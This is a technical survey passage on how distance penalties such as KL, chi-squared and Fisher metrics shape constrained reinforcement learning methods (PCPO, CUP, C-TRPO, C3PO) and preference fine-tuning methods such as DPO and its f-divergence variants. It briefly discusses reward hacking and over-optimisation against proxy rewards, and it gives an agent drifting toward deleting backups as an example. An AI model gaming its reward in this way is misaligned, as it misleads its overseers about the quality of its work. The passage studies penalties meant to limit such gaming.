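Liu and colleagues also replace the lower bound with an exact worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do well under the least favourable one. Let x be the rise in the proxy in standard deviations. The guaranteed improvement in true reward is then

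$$r\,x-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-x^2}.$$

This formula and the earlier bound both cross zero at x² = (1 − r²)χ², so the same policies are certain to improve on the reference policy under either one, and only the size of the guarantee differs. With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the earlier bound guarantees 0.25 and the exact formula guarantees 0.28.

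In the same five environments, policies trained on the worst case had higher worst-case rewards than those trained with the original method and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also used the worst-case reward to tune r without consulting the true reward, choosing values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### What changes for agents that use tools

The RLHF column has only two penalties because, for a chatbot that answers once, measuring distance between actions gives the same result as measuring it between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this also holds for KL when each token counts as a separate action, provided the KL between actions is summed over the response. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues, whose RLHF task also ends after one response, tested agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

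For such agents, what counts as a state determines whether the two kinds of distance differ. If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned, the two KLs still match, because the tools' probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. An ordinary KL penalty summed over the agent's tokens is therefore already an occupancy penalty on transcripts.

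A penalty on states differs from a penalty on tokens when the developer defines states by their consequences, such as the files on a server or the balance of an account. Many transcripts lead to the same files, so a distance between those states ignores changes in wording and measures changes in outcome. If an agent learns to phrase its commands differently, the token penalty would apply but the state penalty would not. If an agent becomes slightly more likely to delete backups at each step, the penalty per token could be small even though the distribution of final states changes a lot.

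If the steps of a transcript are independent, 1 + χ² for the whole transcript is the product of 1 + χ² for each step. A hundred steps with a chi-squared of 0.05 each therefore give the whole transcript a chi-squared of about 130, while the per-step average stays at 0.05. A penalty strength tuned for single responses would be far too strict on whole transcripts, and a penalty on the per-step average would miss most of the accumulated change.

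## Correcting each update in constrained reinforcement learning

Many methods in constrained reinforcement learning measure distance from the latest policy at every update. The steps are so small that forward KL, reverse KL and chi-squared all reduce to the same quadratic form, given by the Fisher matrix. The remaining choice is between this form and Euclidean distance on the parameters. That choice can still decide where training ends, because thousands of updates repeat the same small bias.

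### The two steps of PCPO

Yang and colleagues call their two-step method Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO). Let g and h be the gradients of the expected reward and the expected cost with respect to the parameters θ. Let m = d − J_C(π_k) be the margin by which the current policy's expected cost is below the limit d. If m is negative, the policy is over the limit.

The reward step looks for the change v that gains the most reward within a trust region of radius δ:

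$$\max_v\; g^\top v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12 v^\top F v\le\delta.$$

At the maximum, g is proportional to Fv. The step therefore follows the natural gradient:

$$v=\eta F^{-1}g,\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}.$$

This gives an intermediate policy with parameters θ′ = θ_k + v. If its estimated cost is within the limit, PCPO keeps it. Otherwise PCPO solves

$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12(\theta-\theta')^\top L(\theta-\theta')\quad\text{subject to}\quad h^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le m,$$

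where L is again the identity matrix for Euclidean distance and F for KL. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives L(θ − θ′) = −μh, so the correction runs along −L⁻¹h. The multiplier μ takes the value that brings the estimated cost exactly to the limit. Together the two steps give

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta F^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\eta\,h^\top F^{-1}g-m}{h^\top L^{-1}h}\right)L^{-1}h.$$

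The reward step uses F in both versions.

The update in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the one-step method of Achiam and colleagues, has no solution if the current policy exceeds the cost limit by so much that no policy in the trust region is safe. CPO then takes a step that only lowers the cost. PCPO's update always has a solution and can keep improving the reward while lowering the cost.

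For the KL projection, Yang and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on the damage from one update. Starting from a safe policy, the new expected cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

ε_C is the largest average change in future cost, from any state, when the agent takes one action under the new policy and then follows the old one. In their point-mass circle task, with δ = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 563 ε_C. The cost limit was 5, so ε_C would have to be below 0.009 to guarantee that the cost stays under twice the limit.

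### Where the updates stop

Training stops when an update returns the policy it started from. If this happens at the limit, m is zero and the correction exactly cancels the reward step:

$$\eta F^{-1}g=\mu L^{-1}h,\qquad \mu>0.$$

When L = F, the inverse matrices cancel and g is a positive multiple of h. This is the usual first-order condition for a constrained optimum. Every small change that would raise the reward would also raise the cost and so violate the constraint.

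When L is the identity, the condition is that F⁻¹g is a positive multiple of h, so the natural gradient of the reward points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient of the cost. The ordinary gradients g and h then point in the same direction only if multiplying h by F leaves its direction unchanged, which is rarely true.

A two-parameter example shows the difference. Let the reward be −½[(x−2)² + (y−2)²], the cost be x + y with a limit of 2, and the Fisher matrix be diag(4, 1). The reward gradient is (2−x, 2−y) and the cost gradient is (1, 1). The best safe point is (1, 1), with a reward of −1.

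| Reward step | Correction | Stops at | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Fisher | (1, 1) | −1 |
| Euclidean | Euclidean | (1, 1) | −1 |
| Fisher | Euclidean | (0.4, 1.6) | −1.36 |
| Euclidean | Fisher | (1.6, 0.4) | −1.36 |

We can check PCPO's Euclidean version at (0.4, 1.6), where the natural gradient is (1.6/4, 0.4) = (0.4, 0.4). This is parallel to (1, 1), so the correction removes all of it. If we start the same method at the true optimum, the natural gradient is (0.25, 1). The correction subtracts 0.625 from both components, and the policy moves away from the optimum along the limit in the direction (−0.375, 0.375).

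All four pairs end exactly at the limit, so the mismatch lowers reward without making the policy less safe. The size of the reduction depends on how unevenly the Fisher matrix weights the parameters. Replacing diag(4, 1) with diag(κ, 1) moves the stopping point as follows.

| κ | Fisher step with Euclidean correction stops at | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 4 | (0.40, 1.60) | −1.36 |
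| 25 | (0.08, 1.92) | −1.85 |
| 100 | (0.02, 1.98) | −1.96 |

The stopping point also depends on the arbitrary units of the parameters. If we described the policy in the first example with 2x in place of x, the Fisher matrix would become the identity and the mismatch would disappear. Matched pairs don't have this problem, because rescaling a parameter doesn't change whether a policy is a constrained optimum.

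The same argument applies to any optimiser that multiplies the reward gradient by the inverse of some matrix P. The optimiser's updates stop at constrained optima if the correction uses L = P or a multiple of it. A developer who adds a projection to an existing training loop therefore needs to know which metric the loop's updates use.

### Two doubtful results in the PCPO paper

Yang and colleagues derive the same stopping conditions and also bound how much the reward changes with each update. When the update starts from a safe policy and the safe set is convex, their bound for the Fisher projection implies that sufficiently small steps always raise the reward, unless the policy has stopped moving.

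The bound for the Euclidean projection implies a similar improvement whenever no eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F exceeds 1, but the example above contradicts it. Dividing F by 4 gives diag(1, 0.25), which meets the condition and doesn't change any stopping point. From (1, 1), the Euclidean version still moves along the limit, which can only reduce the reward because (1, 1) is the best safe point. The error is in a step of the proof that compares two sums term by term without accounting for terms of opposite sign.

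They also suggest choosing between the projections by the singular values of F, using the Euclidean one only when the ratio of the largest to the smallest is below a cap. The cap relies on equating the largest singular value of F⁻¹ with the smallest singular value of F, but the first is the reciprocal of the second. The argument therefore does not support choosing a projection by that ratio.

Their non-convex example should also be read with care. The task is to maximise 5x² − y² subject to x + y ≤ −1, starting from (0.5, −2). In their plots, the KL version stops at a local optimum, while the Euclidean version escapes and gains reward without limit. They list (0.75, −1.75), (0.25, −1.25) and (−0.25, −0.75) as points where the KL version stops. The reward gradient is (10x, −2y), which at those points is (7.5, 3.5), (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, 1.5). Only the gradient at (0.25, −1.25) is a positive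 multiple of (1, 1), as the condition requires.

Even that point, (0.25, −1.25), isn't a local optimum. Along the limit, y = −1 − x and the reward is 4x² − 2x − 1, which is lowest at x = 0.25, so a policy there could gain reward by moving along the limit in either direction. The problem has no local optimum, since the gradient is zero only at (0, 0), outside the safe set. With small enough steps, the KL version would climb away from (0.25, −1.25) unless it landed there exactly.

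The paper doesn't give the Fisher matrix used for the plots. If it was diagonal, its first entry must be at least five times its second for the Euclidean version to have no stopping point on the limit. With diag(5, 1) and small steps, both versions first reach the limit near (0.62, −1.62), where the reward is −0.71. The reward then rises under the KL version. The Euclidean version moves the other way, and its reward falls to the low point of −1.25 before rising on the far side. A mismatched correction can therefore cross a dip in the reward because it isn't following the reward.

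### What happened in training

Yang and colleagues tested both projections on four tasks, with five runs each:

- In gather, an agent collects green apples but may pick up only a limited number of red fruit.
- In circle, it earns reward for moving around a wide circle but has to stay within a smaller safe region.
- In grid, it controls traffic lights and may not keep them red for more than seven seconds at a time.
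- In bottleneck, it steers autonomous vehicles through a merge without slowing human drivers for more than ten seconds.

They ran gather and circle with two agents, a simple point mass and a simulated ant robot, which makes six combinations.

The reward rose more steadily with the KL projection in all six tasks. With the Euclidean projection, it fluctuated in both circle tasks and in ant gather. This fits the stopping analysis, in which a Euclidean correction can undo part of the reward step. Neither projection had the higher final reward in every task. The reward with the Euclidean projection was lower in point-mass gather but higher in ant circle after about 2,250 updates.

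But the Euclidean version had fewer safety violations over the whole of training in four of the six combinations. The exceptions were the two point-mass tasks, which have the smallest state spaces. When the researchers set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area in the point-mass tasks, the Euclidean version's cost varied widely in the circle task, and the method settled on a policy with poor reward in the gather task.

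"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" (PCPO) attributes the extra violations under KL to the Fisher matrix, F. PCPO approximates F⁻¹h with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution of Fu = h over repeated iterations. The experiments allowed ten. The method converges slowly if F is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. By the standard worst-case bound, ten iterations leave at most 27% of the starting error when the ratio is 100, and twenty leave at most 4%. When the ratio is 10,000, the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction in error even after twenty iterations.

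In the grid task, the KL version oddly broke the limit more than Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which does not account for the limit. Doubling the iterations to twenty reduced both the error in the correction and the violations, which supports the view that the error caused the violations.

A badly computed direction probably leads to real violations indirectly, by making the correction too large. Suppose the computer returns an inaccurate direction u instead of F⁻¹h. Subtracting enough of u still brings the linear estimate of the cost exactly to the limit, provided that moving along −u lowers the cost. But the correction is larger than necessary, and the linear estimate is less reliable for larger steps.

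A result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) suggests why Euclidean corrections might be safer even with exact arithmetic. The error of a linear cost estimate is at most half the cost's greatest curvature times the squared Euclidean length of the step. Starting from a safe policy, a Euclidean projection can't make the total step longer in parameters than the reward step, but a Fisher projection can, because F⁻¹ magnifies movement in directions that barely change behaviour.

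As F becomes more ill-conditioned, a Euclidean correction may sacrifice more reward, but the Fisher correction also becomes harder to compute. The obvious first step is to run more conjugate gradient iterations and check the residual Fu − h before changing the distance.

Dai and colleagues' method, CGPO, instead avoids the mismatch by using a Euclidean trust region and a linear cost limit, so in the example it would stop at (1, 1) without the Fisher matrix. But it needs a simulator, or a learned model of one, that can calculate how the cost changes with the policy's parameters.

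They also identify an error that no choice of L can fix. Safety benchmarks usually limit the total cost of a fixed-length episode, but CPO and its successors estimate changes in cost as if the episode never ended and later costs were discounted. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, these estimates had relative errors above 1.0, so the error was larger than the change being estimated. A projection based on such an estimate finds the nearest policy that meets the wrong limit.

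### Projecting without the Fisher matrix

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, keep the two steps but drop the approximations. Their method, CUP, improves the reward with a penalty on the square root of the KL from the old policy. For the correction, it minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)+\nu\,(\text{estimated cost of }\pi-d),$$

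where π′ is the intermediate policy. The cost estimate includes a safety allowance that grows with the KL from the old policy. The multiplier ν rises while the estimated cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Ordinary gradient steps update the policy and ν together, so CUP never has to invert a matrix or replace the KL with a quadratic.

The KL in this correction has the intermediate policy as its first argument, so it is a forward KL if we treat that policy as the reference. CUP uses the exact KL, so the direction could matter if a correction were large.

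CUP did much better than PCPO in its own paper's experiments on simulated robots. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Task (cost limit) | PCPO reward | PCPO cost | CUP reward | CUP cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 91 | 174.8 | 1,744 | 99.1 |
| Hopper (83) | 215 | 36.6 | 2,026 | 80.0 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 37.7 | 74.4 | 33.4 | 23.3 |
| Humanoid (20) | 962 | 48.7 | 1,067 | 19.9 |
| Humanoid circle (50) | 525 | 50.8 | 769 | 48.2 |

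PCPO ended over the limit in four of the five tasks and CUP in none. The paper attributes PCPO's violations to its linear and quadratic approximations, but the methods differ in other ways, including how they estimate the cost and how many gradient steps they take on each batch. CUP may also stop correcting before ν has grown large enough, whereas a PCPO correction always reaches its linear estimate of the limit.

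### Building the limit into the distance

*Embedding Safety into RL* does away with the separate correction. Its method, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), changes the distance so that policies near the limit count as far away. If A is the estimated rise in cost from the old policy π_k to the new policy π, the new margin is m − A, and *Embedding Safety into RL* defines the distance as

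$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)+\beta\,\big[\phi(m-A)-\phi(m)+\phi'(m)A\big].$$

The first term is the usual KL averaged over visited states. In the second, φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as the margin shrinks to zero. The bracket measures how far φ at the new margin lies above its tangent at the old margin, and β sets its weight.

With φ(x) = −log x, the bracket depends only on the share of the margin that an update uses. It is 0.19 when the update uses half of the margin, 1.4 at 90% and 3.6 at 99%. It is infinite at the limit, so a trust region of any finite radius contains only policies whose estimated cost is within the limit.

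The experiments used φ(x) = x log x instead, because it performed better. With this φ, the bracket stays finite and equals m when the update uses up the whole margin, though its slope becomes infinite there. If βm is smaller than the trust region's radius, the region can reach the edge of the safe set, but the definition still excludes policies beyond it. In the paper's theoretical version, the old policy is the distance's first argument, and the distance is infinite at the edge for either φ.

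Like TRPO, C-TRPO replaces its distance with a quadratic approximation. For φ(x) = x log x, the matrix F becomes F + (β/m)hhᵀ. Inverting this gives the direction of the update:

$$F^{-1}g-\frac{h^\top F^{-1}g}{m/\beta+h^\top F^{-1}h}\,F^{-1}h.$$

When the margin is large, the second term is small and the update follows the natural gradient. As the margin approaches zero, the update direction becomes the one PCPO takes at the limit with the Fisher projection. C-TRPO therefore applies PCPO's matched correction gradually, starting well before the policy reaches the limit, whereas PCPO applies it only when a step would cross the limit.

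In the two-parameter example, the point (0.35, 1.55) lies just inside the limit, close to where the mismatched version of PCPO stops. The natural gradient there is (0.41, 0.45), which points almost straight at the limit. With β = 1, C-TRPO's direction is (0.25, −0.19), which runs nearly parallel to the limit, towards the optimum at (1, 1), and raises the cost 7% as much as the natural gradient does.

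The formula also slows movement away from the limit, since the second term cancels any large change in cost, up or down. This may explain why C-TRPO can get stuck at the limit in tasks where training starts with an unsafe policy, as *Embedding Safety into RL* reports. To counter this, once a policy goes over the limit, C-TRPO ignores the reward and lowers the cost until it is below 80% of the limit.

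In theory, training that starts with a safe policy stays safe and converges to the highest reward a safe policy can earn, assuming infinitely small steps, exact estimates and parameters that can represent every policy. If several safe policies earn that reward, training converges to the one nearest the starting policy under the modified distance. When there are several cost limits, this policy reaches as few of them as it can without losing reward. An ordinary penalty for being near a limit would also leave a margin, but it would change which policy is best.

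### How well the barrier works in practice

The C-TRPO experiments used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Four reward a simulated robot for covering distance but limit its speed, and four involve navigating around hazards. Each task had five runs of 10 million steps. The table shows the final reward and the total violation, which is the excess cost summed over all of training.

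| Task | Reward: PCPO | Reward: CPO | Reward: C-TRPO | Violation: PCPO | Violation: CPO | Violation: C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,710 | 3,107 | 3,099 | 251 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,228 | 2,824 | 2,834 | 81 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Humanoid | 4,632 | 5,570 | 5,513 | 56 | 117 | 186 |
| Hopper | 1,285 | 1,696 | 1,669 | 1,423 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Car button | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 7,334 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
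| Point goal | 18.8 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 2,674 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Racecar circle | 6.9 | 29.8 | 30.3 | 4,060 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point push | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1,825 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

C-TRPO earned about as much reward as CPO throughout. It had over two thirds fewer violations than CPO in three of the speed-limited tasks and about a third fewer in racecar circle. In point goal and point push the reduction was about 3%, well within the noise, and in humanoid and car button C-TRPO had more violations than CPO. C-TRPO earned more reward than PCPO in seven tasks and had fewer violations in five.

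The recovery rule explains only part of the improvement over CPO. When the researchers gave CPO the same rule and removed it from C-TRPO, C-TRPO still had fewer violations on average. Raising β above 1 began to reduce reward, partly because the added term is noisier than the KL divergence.

A barrier in the distance doesn't prevent violations if the margin is wrong. C-TRPO ended above the cost limit of 25 in three of the eight tasks, with final costs of 36.8 in car button, 29.6 in point goal and 27.1 in point push. m and A are estimated from samples, and adding noise to the cost estimates in the ant task increased violations.

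CUP, which had met every limit in its own paper, ended over the limit in five of the eight tasks here. It also had more total violation than PCPO, CPO or C-TRPO in every one. Similarly, PCPO was the only method to meet the limits in all tasks in its own paper, but it broke most of them in the CUP experiments. Each set of researchers chose the tasks and settings and found its own method ahead, so these rankings are weak evidence about which correction is best.

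### A cheaper version

C-TRPO still needs conjugate gradients, which makes it expensive for large networks, and its distance is undefined once the policy is unsafe. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, address both problems. The same three researchers developed C-TRPO. Their newer method, C3PO, starts from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits each update by clipping probability ratios, and adds one penalty to its loss:

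$$\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;A-\min(m,\,wm)\big).$$

While the policy is safe, an update may use up a fraction w of the remaining margin without penalty. With w = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, a run that always used its full allowance would halve its margin in about 14 updates and have a tenth left after about 45, so it would approach the limit without crossing it. If the policy is already unsafe, the margin m is negative and the penalty applies until the estimated cost is back at the limit. With w = 1, C3PO becomes P3O, an earlier method that applies no penalty until an update would cross the limit.

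This penalty reproduces the barrier with φ(x) = −log x. Under that barrier, a fixed radius lets each update use up the same fraction of the margin, and w = 0.05 corresponds to a radius of about 0.0013. Under the x log x barrier from the C-TRPO experiments, that fraction would grow as the margin shrank.

Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on the same eight tasks. It earned more average reward than C-TRPO in five, but in two of those its final cost was far over the limit of 25, at 53.4 in car button and 37.9 in point goal. Its best result within the limit was in point push, where it earned 4.5 compared with C-TRPO's 1.0, although both figures varied a lot between runs. C3PO was too cautious in humanoid, where its cost was only 1.2 and it earned 5,389 compared with C-TRPO's 5,746.

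The results are some evidence that approaching the limit slowly increases the final reward, but C3PO and C-TRPO also use different optimisers, so comparing them doesn't isolate this effect. P3O is a closer comparison because its loss differs from C3PO's mainly in w. C3PO's reward was far higher than P3O's in the four navigation tasks (for example, 25.9 compared with 0.9 in racecar circle), but lower in three of the four speed-limited tasks.

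### Changing the distance underneath

The KL part of these trust regions is open to change as well. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, replace it with the squared Hellinger distance, which for one state is

$$1-\sum_a\sqrt{\pi(a)\,\pi_k(a)}.$$

They are concerned that the few actions whose probability rises sharply despite a small average KL can destabilise the next update. They report better overall performance than KL-based methods on simulated control tasks, but their methods have no cost limit.

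For a small step v, the squared Hellinger distance is about ⅛vᵀFv, a quarter of the KL. Replacing the KL with it in C-TRPO would therefore have the same effect, after the quadratic approximation, as multiplying β and the trust region's radius by four. The replacement wouldn't change PCPO's projection, because multiplying L by a constant doesn't change which policy is nearest.

The replacement can matter in methods that use the probability ratios directly, such as BPPO, Trivedi and colleagues' variant of PPO that clips the square root of each ratio. With a clipping range of 0.2, raising an action's probability beyond 1.44 times its old value, or lowering it below 0.64 times, earns no further credit in the update. C3PO inherits PPO's clipping, so a developer could make the same change there without altering the cost penalty.

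## Choosing the distance in preference fine-tuning

The methods in the last section need a cost function and fresh samples from the policy, but language model developers often have only a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. They still choose how to measure distance from the reference model, and here that choice changes the training loss.

### From a penalty to a loss

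Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response w to response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is an unknown reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ordinary RLHF first estimates r and then maximises it with a reverse-KL penalty. The known solution to this maximisation is q(a) = p(a)e^{r(a)/β}/Z, which DPO solves for the reward to get r(a) = β log(q(a)/p(a)) + β log Z. The two responses answer the same prompt, so the Z term cancels in r(w) − r(l). Training then adjusts q until these implied rewards predict the recorded preferences.

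Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend the derivation to other f-divergences. Write u for the ratio q(a)/p(a). Maximising the reward minus β times the divergence, with a multiplier ν to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$r(a)=\beta f'(u)+\nu$$

for every response that keeps some probability. The constant cancels again, so the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l).$$

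The gradient with respect to the log-probability of either response has size β · u f″(u) · σ(−m). The factor u f″(u) determines how strongly training with each penalty acts on a response whose probability has already changed.

| Penalty | f′(u) | u f″(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u + 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 1/u |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1+u)) | 1/(1+u) |
| Half of chi-squared, plus reverse KL | u + log u | 1 + u |

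### Why chi-squared needs some KL

The formula for the implied reward holds only if the best policy gives every response some probability. All four penalties in the table guarantee this, but a chi-squared penalty on its own can give a response zero probability, because its f′ stays finite at zero.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the penalty is 0.1 times half the chi-squared divergence. The best policy always gives the first response. The ratios of its probabilities to the reference model's are 2 and 0, which imply a reward gap of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 instead of 1. Any true gap above 0.2 leads to the same policy, so the reward can't be recovered from the probabilities. A loss built on this formula couldn't represent a preference stronger than 55%, however consistently people chose the first response.

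Huang and colleagues solve the problem by adding reverse KL to chi-squared, which gives the last row of the table. The KL term is needed only for the derivation, and they prove the same guarantee when its weight is any positive fraction of the chi-squared weight.

### The gradient on one pair

The next table compares DPO with the chi-squared mixture at β = 0.1. The first column gives the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses as multiples of their reference values. The other columns give the size of the gradient that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one.

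| Preferred, rejected | DPO: preferred | DPO: rejected | Mixture: preferred | Mixture: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10, 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.245 | 0.033 |
| 100, 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.0003 | 0.000004 |

After the preferred response has become a hundred times as likely, DPO still pushes almost as hard as it did at the start. The mixture pushes harder at first and then nearly stops, because its implied reward grows in proportion to u and soon becomes large enough to explain the preference.

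We can also ask how far one response's probability has to move for the loss to fit a 90% preference, if the other response stays at its reference probability.

| Penalty (β = 0.1) | Preferred response rises by a factor of | Rejected response falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Chi-squared mixture | 20 | 1.3 billion |
| Jensen–Shannon | no rise is enough | 7 billion |
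| Forward KL | no rise is enough | 23 |

For forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, f′ has an upper limit, so training must fit a strong preference mostly by lowering the probability of the rejected response. Real runs change the probabilities of both responses and usually stop long before reaching figures in the billions.

If the rejected response is a harmful answer, a model trained with forward KL fits the preference while still giving that answer at 4% of its original rate. The mixture can reduce a response's probability almost as much as DPO does while keeping any increases in probability small, which looks attractive for safety training.

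### A guarantee against over-optimisation

A model over-optimises when it keeps fitting its preference data better while its responses get worse. Huang and colleagues prove that the chi-squared mixture limits over-optimisation. Their argument is similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues use to bound reward hacking.

Let ε be the typical error of the implied reward differences on the reference model's own responses. For another policy q, define C as the average of q(a)/p(a) under q, which equals 1 + χ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in q's estimated reward is at most about ε√C. The penalty subtracts roughly βC, and

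$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\beta C\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for every C. Errors in the reward can therefore make the trained policy look only slightly better than it is, however far it moves. A KL penalty gives no such protection, because C can be huge while the KL is small.

The penalty also counts against good policies, by about βC*, where C* is the value of C for the policy we hope to match. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained policy falls short of that policy by at most a multiple of √(C*/n). DPO's shortfall depends instead on the worst-covered policy that training could reach.

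The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, rewards within a fixed range, and a network that can represent the best policy. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the ideal β depends on C*, which a developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if people's preferences can be too inconsistent to fit the Bradley–Terry model.

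A four-response task illustrates the difference. A common response has a reference probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.0005 each, and the developer knows only that one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The remaining response has a reward of 0. A thousand comparisons have about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, in which case the data can't show which of the two is good. Suppose this happens and training settles on the wrong one, with β = 0.05.

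| Policy | Common response | Wrong rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared mixture | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

DPO lowers the probability of every response that appears in the data and moves nearly all of that probability to a response that doesn't. Huang and colleagues connect this to DPO's known tendency in practice to make both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. A stronger penalty helps. At β = 0.15, DPO gives the wrong response only 2.6% of the time and scores 0.47. In a more elaborate task, they show that DPO does worse than the mixture at every β.

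The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the average win rate and standard error over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared mixture | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
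| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting, one pass with β = 0.05, the two methods are indistinguishable. The mixture tolerates bad settings better, which matters when a developer can't measure true quality well enough to tune them. Part of that tolerance comes from a stronger penalty, since at any given β the mixture adds a chi-squared term to DPO's full KL term.

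### Accuracy against diversity

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, changing only the divergence. Accuracy measures agreement with the human preferences. Higher entropy means more varied output, as does lower self-BLEU, which measures overlap between responses. The α-divergences lie between forward and reverse KL.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
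|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Forward KL preserved the most variety but learned little compared with guessing, which would score 50%. Jensen–Shannon behaved almost exactly like reverse KL. The table has only one row for each penalty, so it doesn't show whether a larger β for reverse KL would have produced the same trade-off between variety and learning.

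The choice of algorithm affects which distances are practical. When Wang and colleagues added a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to the reward in PPO, training became unstable because those penalties fluctuated far more than reverse KL. Treating the penalty as a separate loss worked better. On a film-review task, the DPO versions earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference model.

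### Fitting a fixed target

A second group of experiments keeps the target policy fixed and varies only the fitting loss, so it doesn't test the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) compared four fitting losses across thirteen tasks, mostly with GPT-2. On a task that rewarded positive sentiment, minimising KL(policy‖target) gave the highest sentiment score and the least variety. Jensen–Shannon was the best compromise overall, and the methods ranked in the same order as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

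Go and colleagues found that minimising KL(target‖policy) did worst when the target required a particular word, such as "Wikileaks", even when they measured the result with that same KL. The method learns from the current model's samples and weights each one by its target probability divided by its current probability. A few rare samples then receive very large weights, which makes the gradient noisy. Larger batches helped but didn't close the gap.

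In another test, the network could match the target exactly. A policy trained with KL(policy‖target) still lost much of its variety early on, but later recovered it. A developer who stopped that run early would have blamed the divergence for a temporary collapse.

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to preference pairs. For each pair, the target gives the preferred response a probability of 1 − ε and the rejected one ε. The method minimises a chosen divergence between this target and the model's implied preference. Every divergence is smallest at the same point, m = log((1 − ε)/ε). As ε approaches zero, KL(target‖policy) becomes the DPO loss.

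When GPT-4 judged dialogue responses from Pythia 2.8B trained with DPO, they beat the dataset's human-preferred responses 37% of the time. EXO, an earlier method that minimises KL(policy‖target), reached 51%, and an α-divergence close to that KL reached 56%. The researchers chose the best α after trying several on this setup, which inflates the 56% figure, and they took the DPO and EXO results from an earlier paper. Their tests on larger models used a version of the loss with no reference model, so those results, including a 45.3% win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark compared with 40.3% for DPO, aren't evidence about any distance from a reference.

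### Image and flow models

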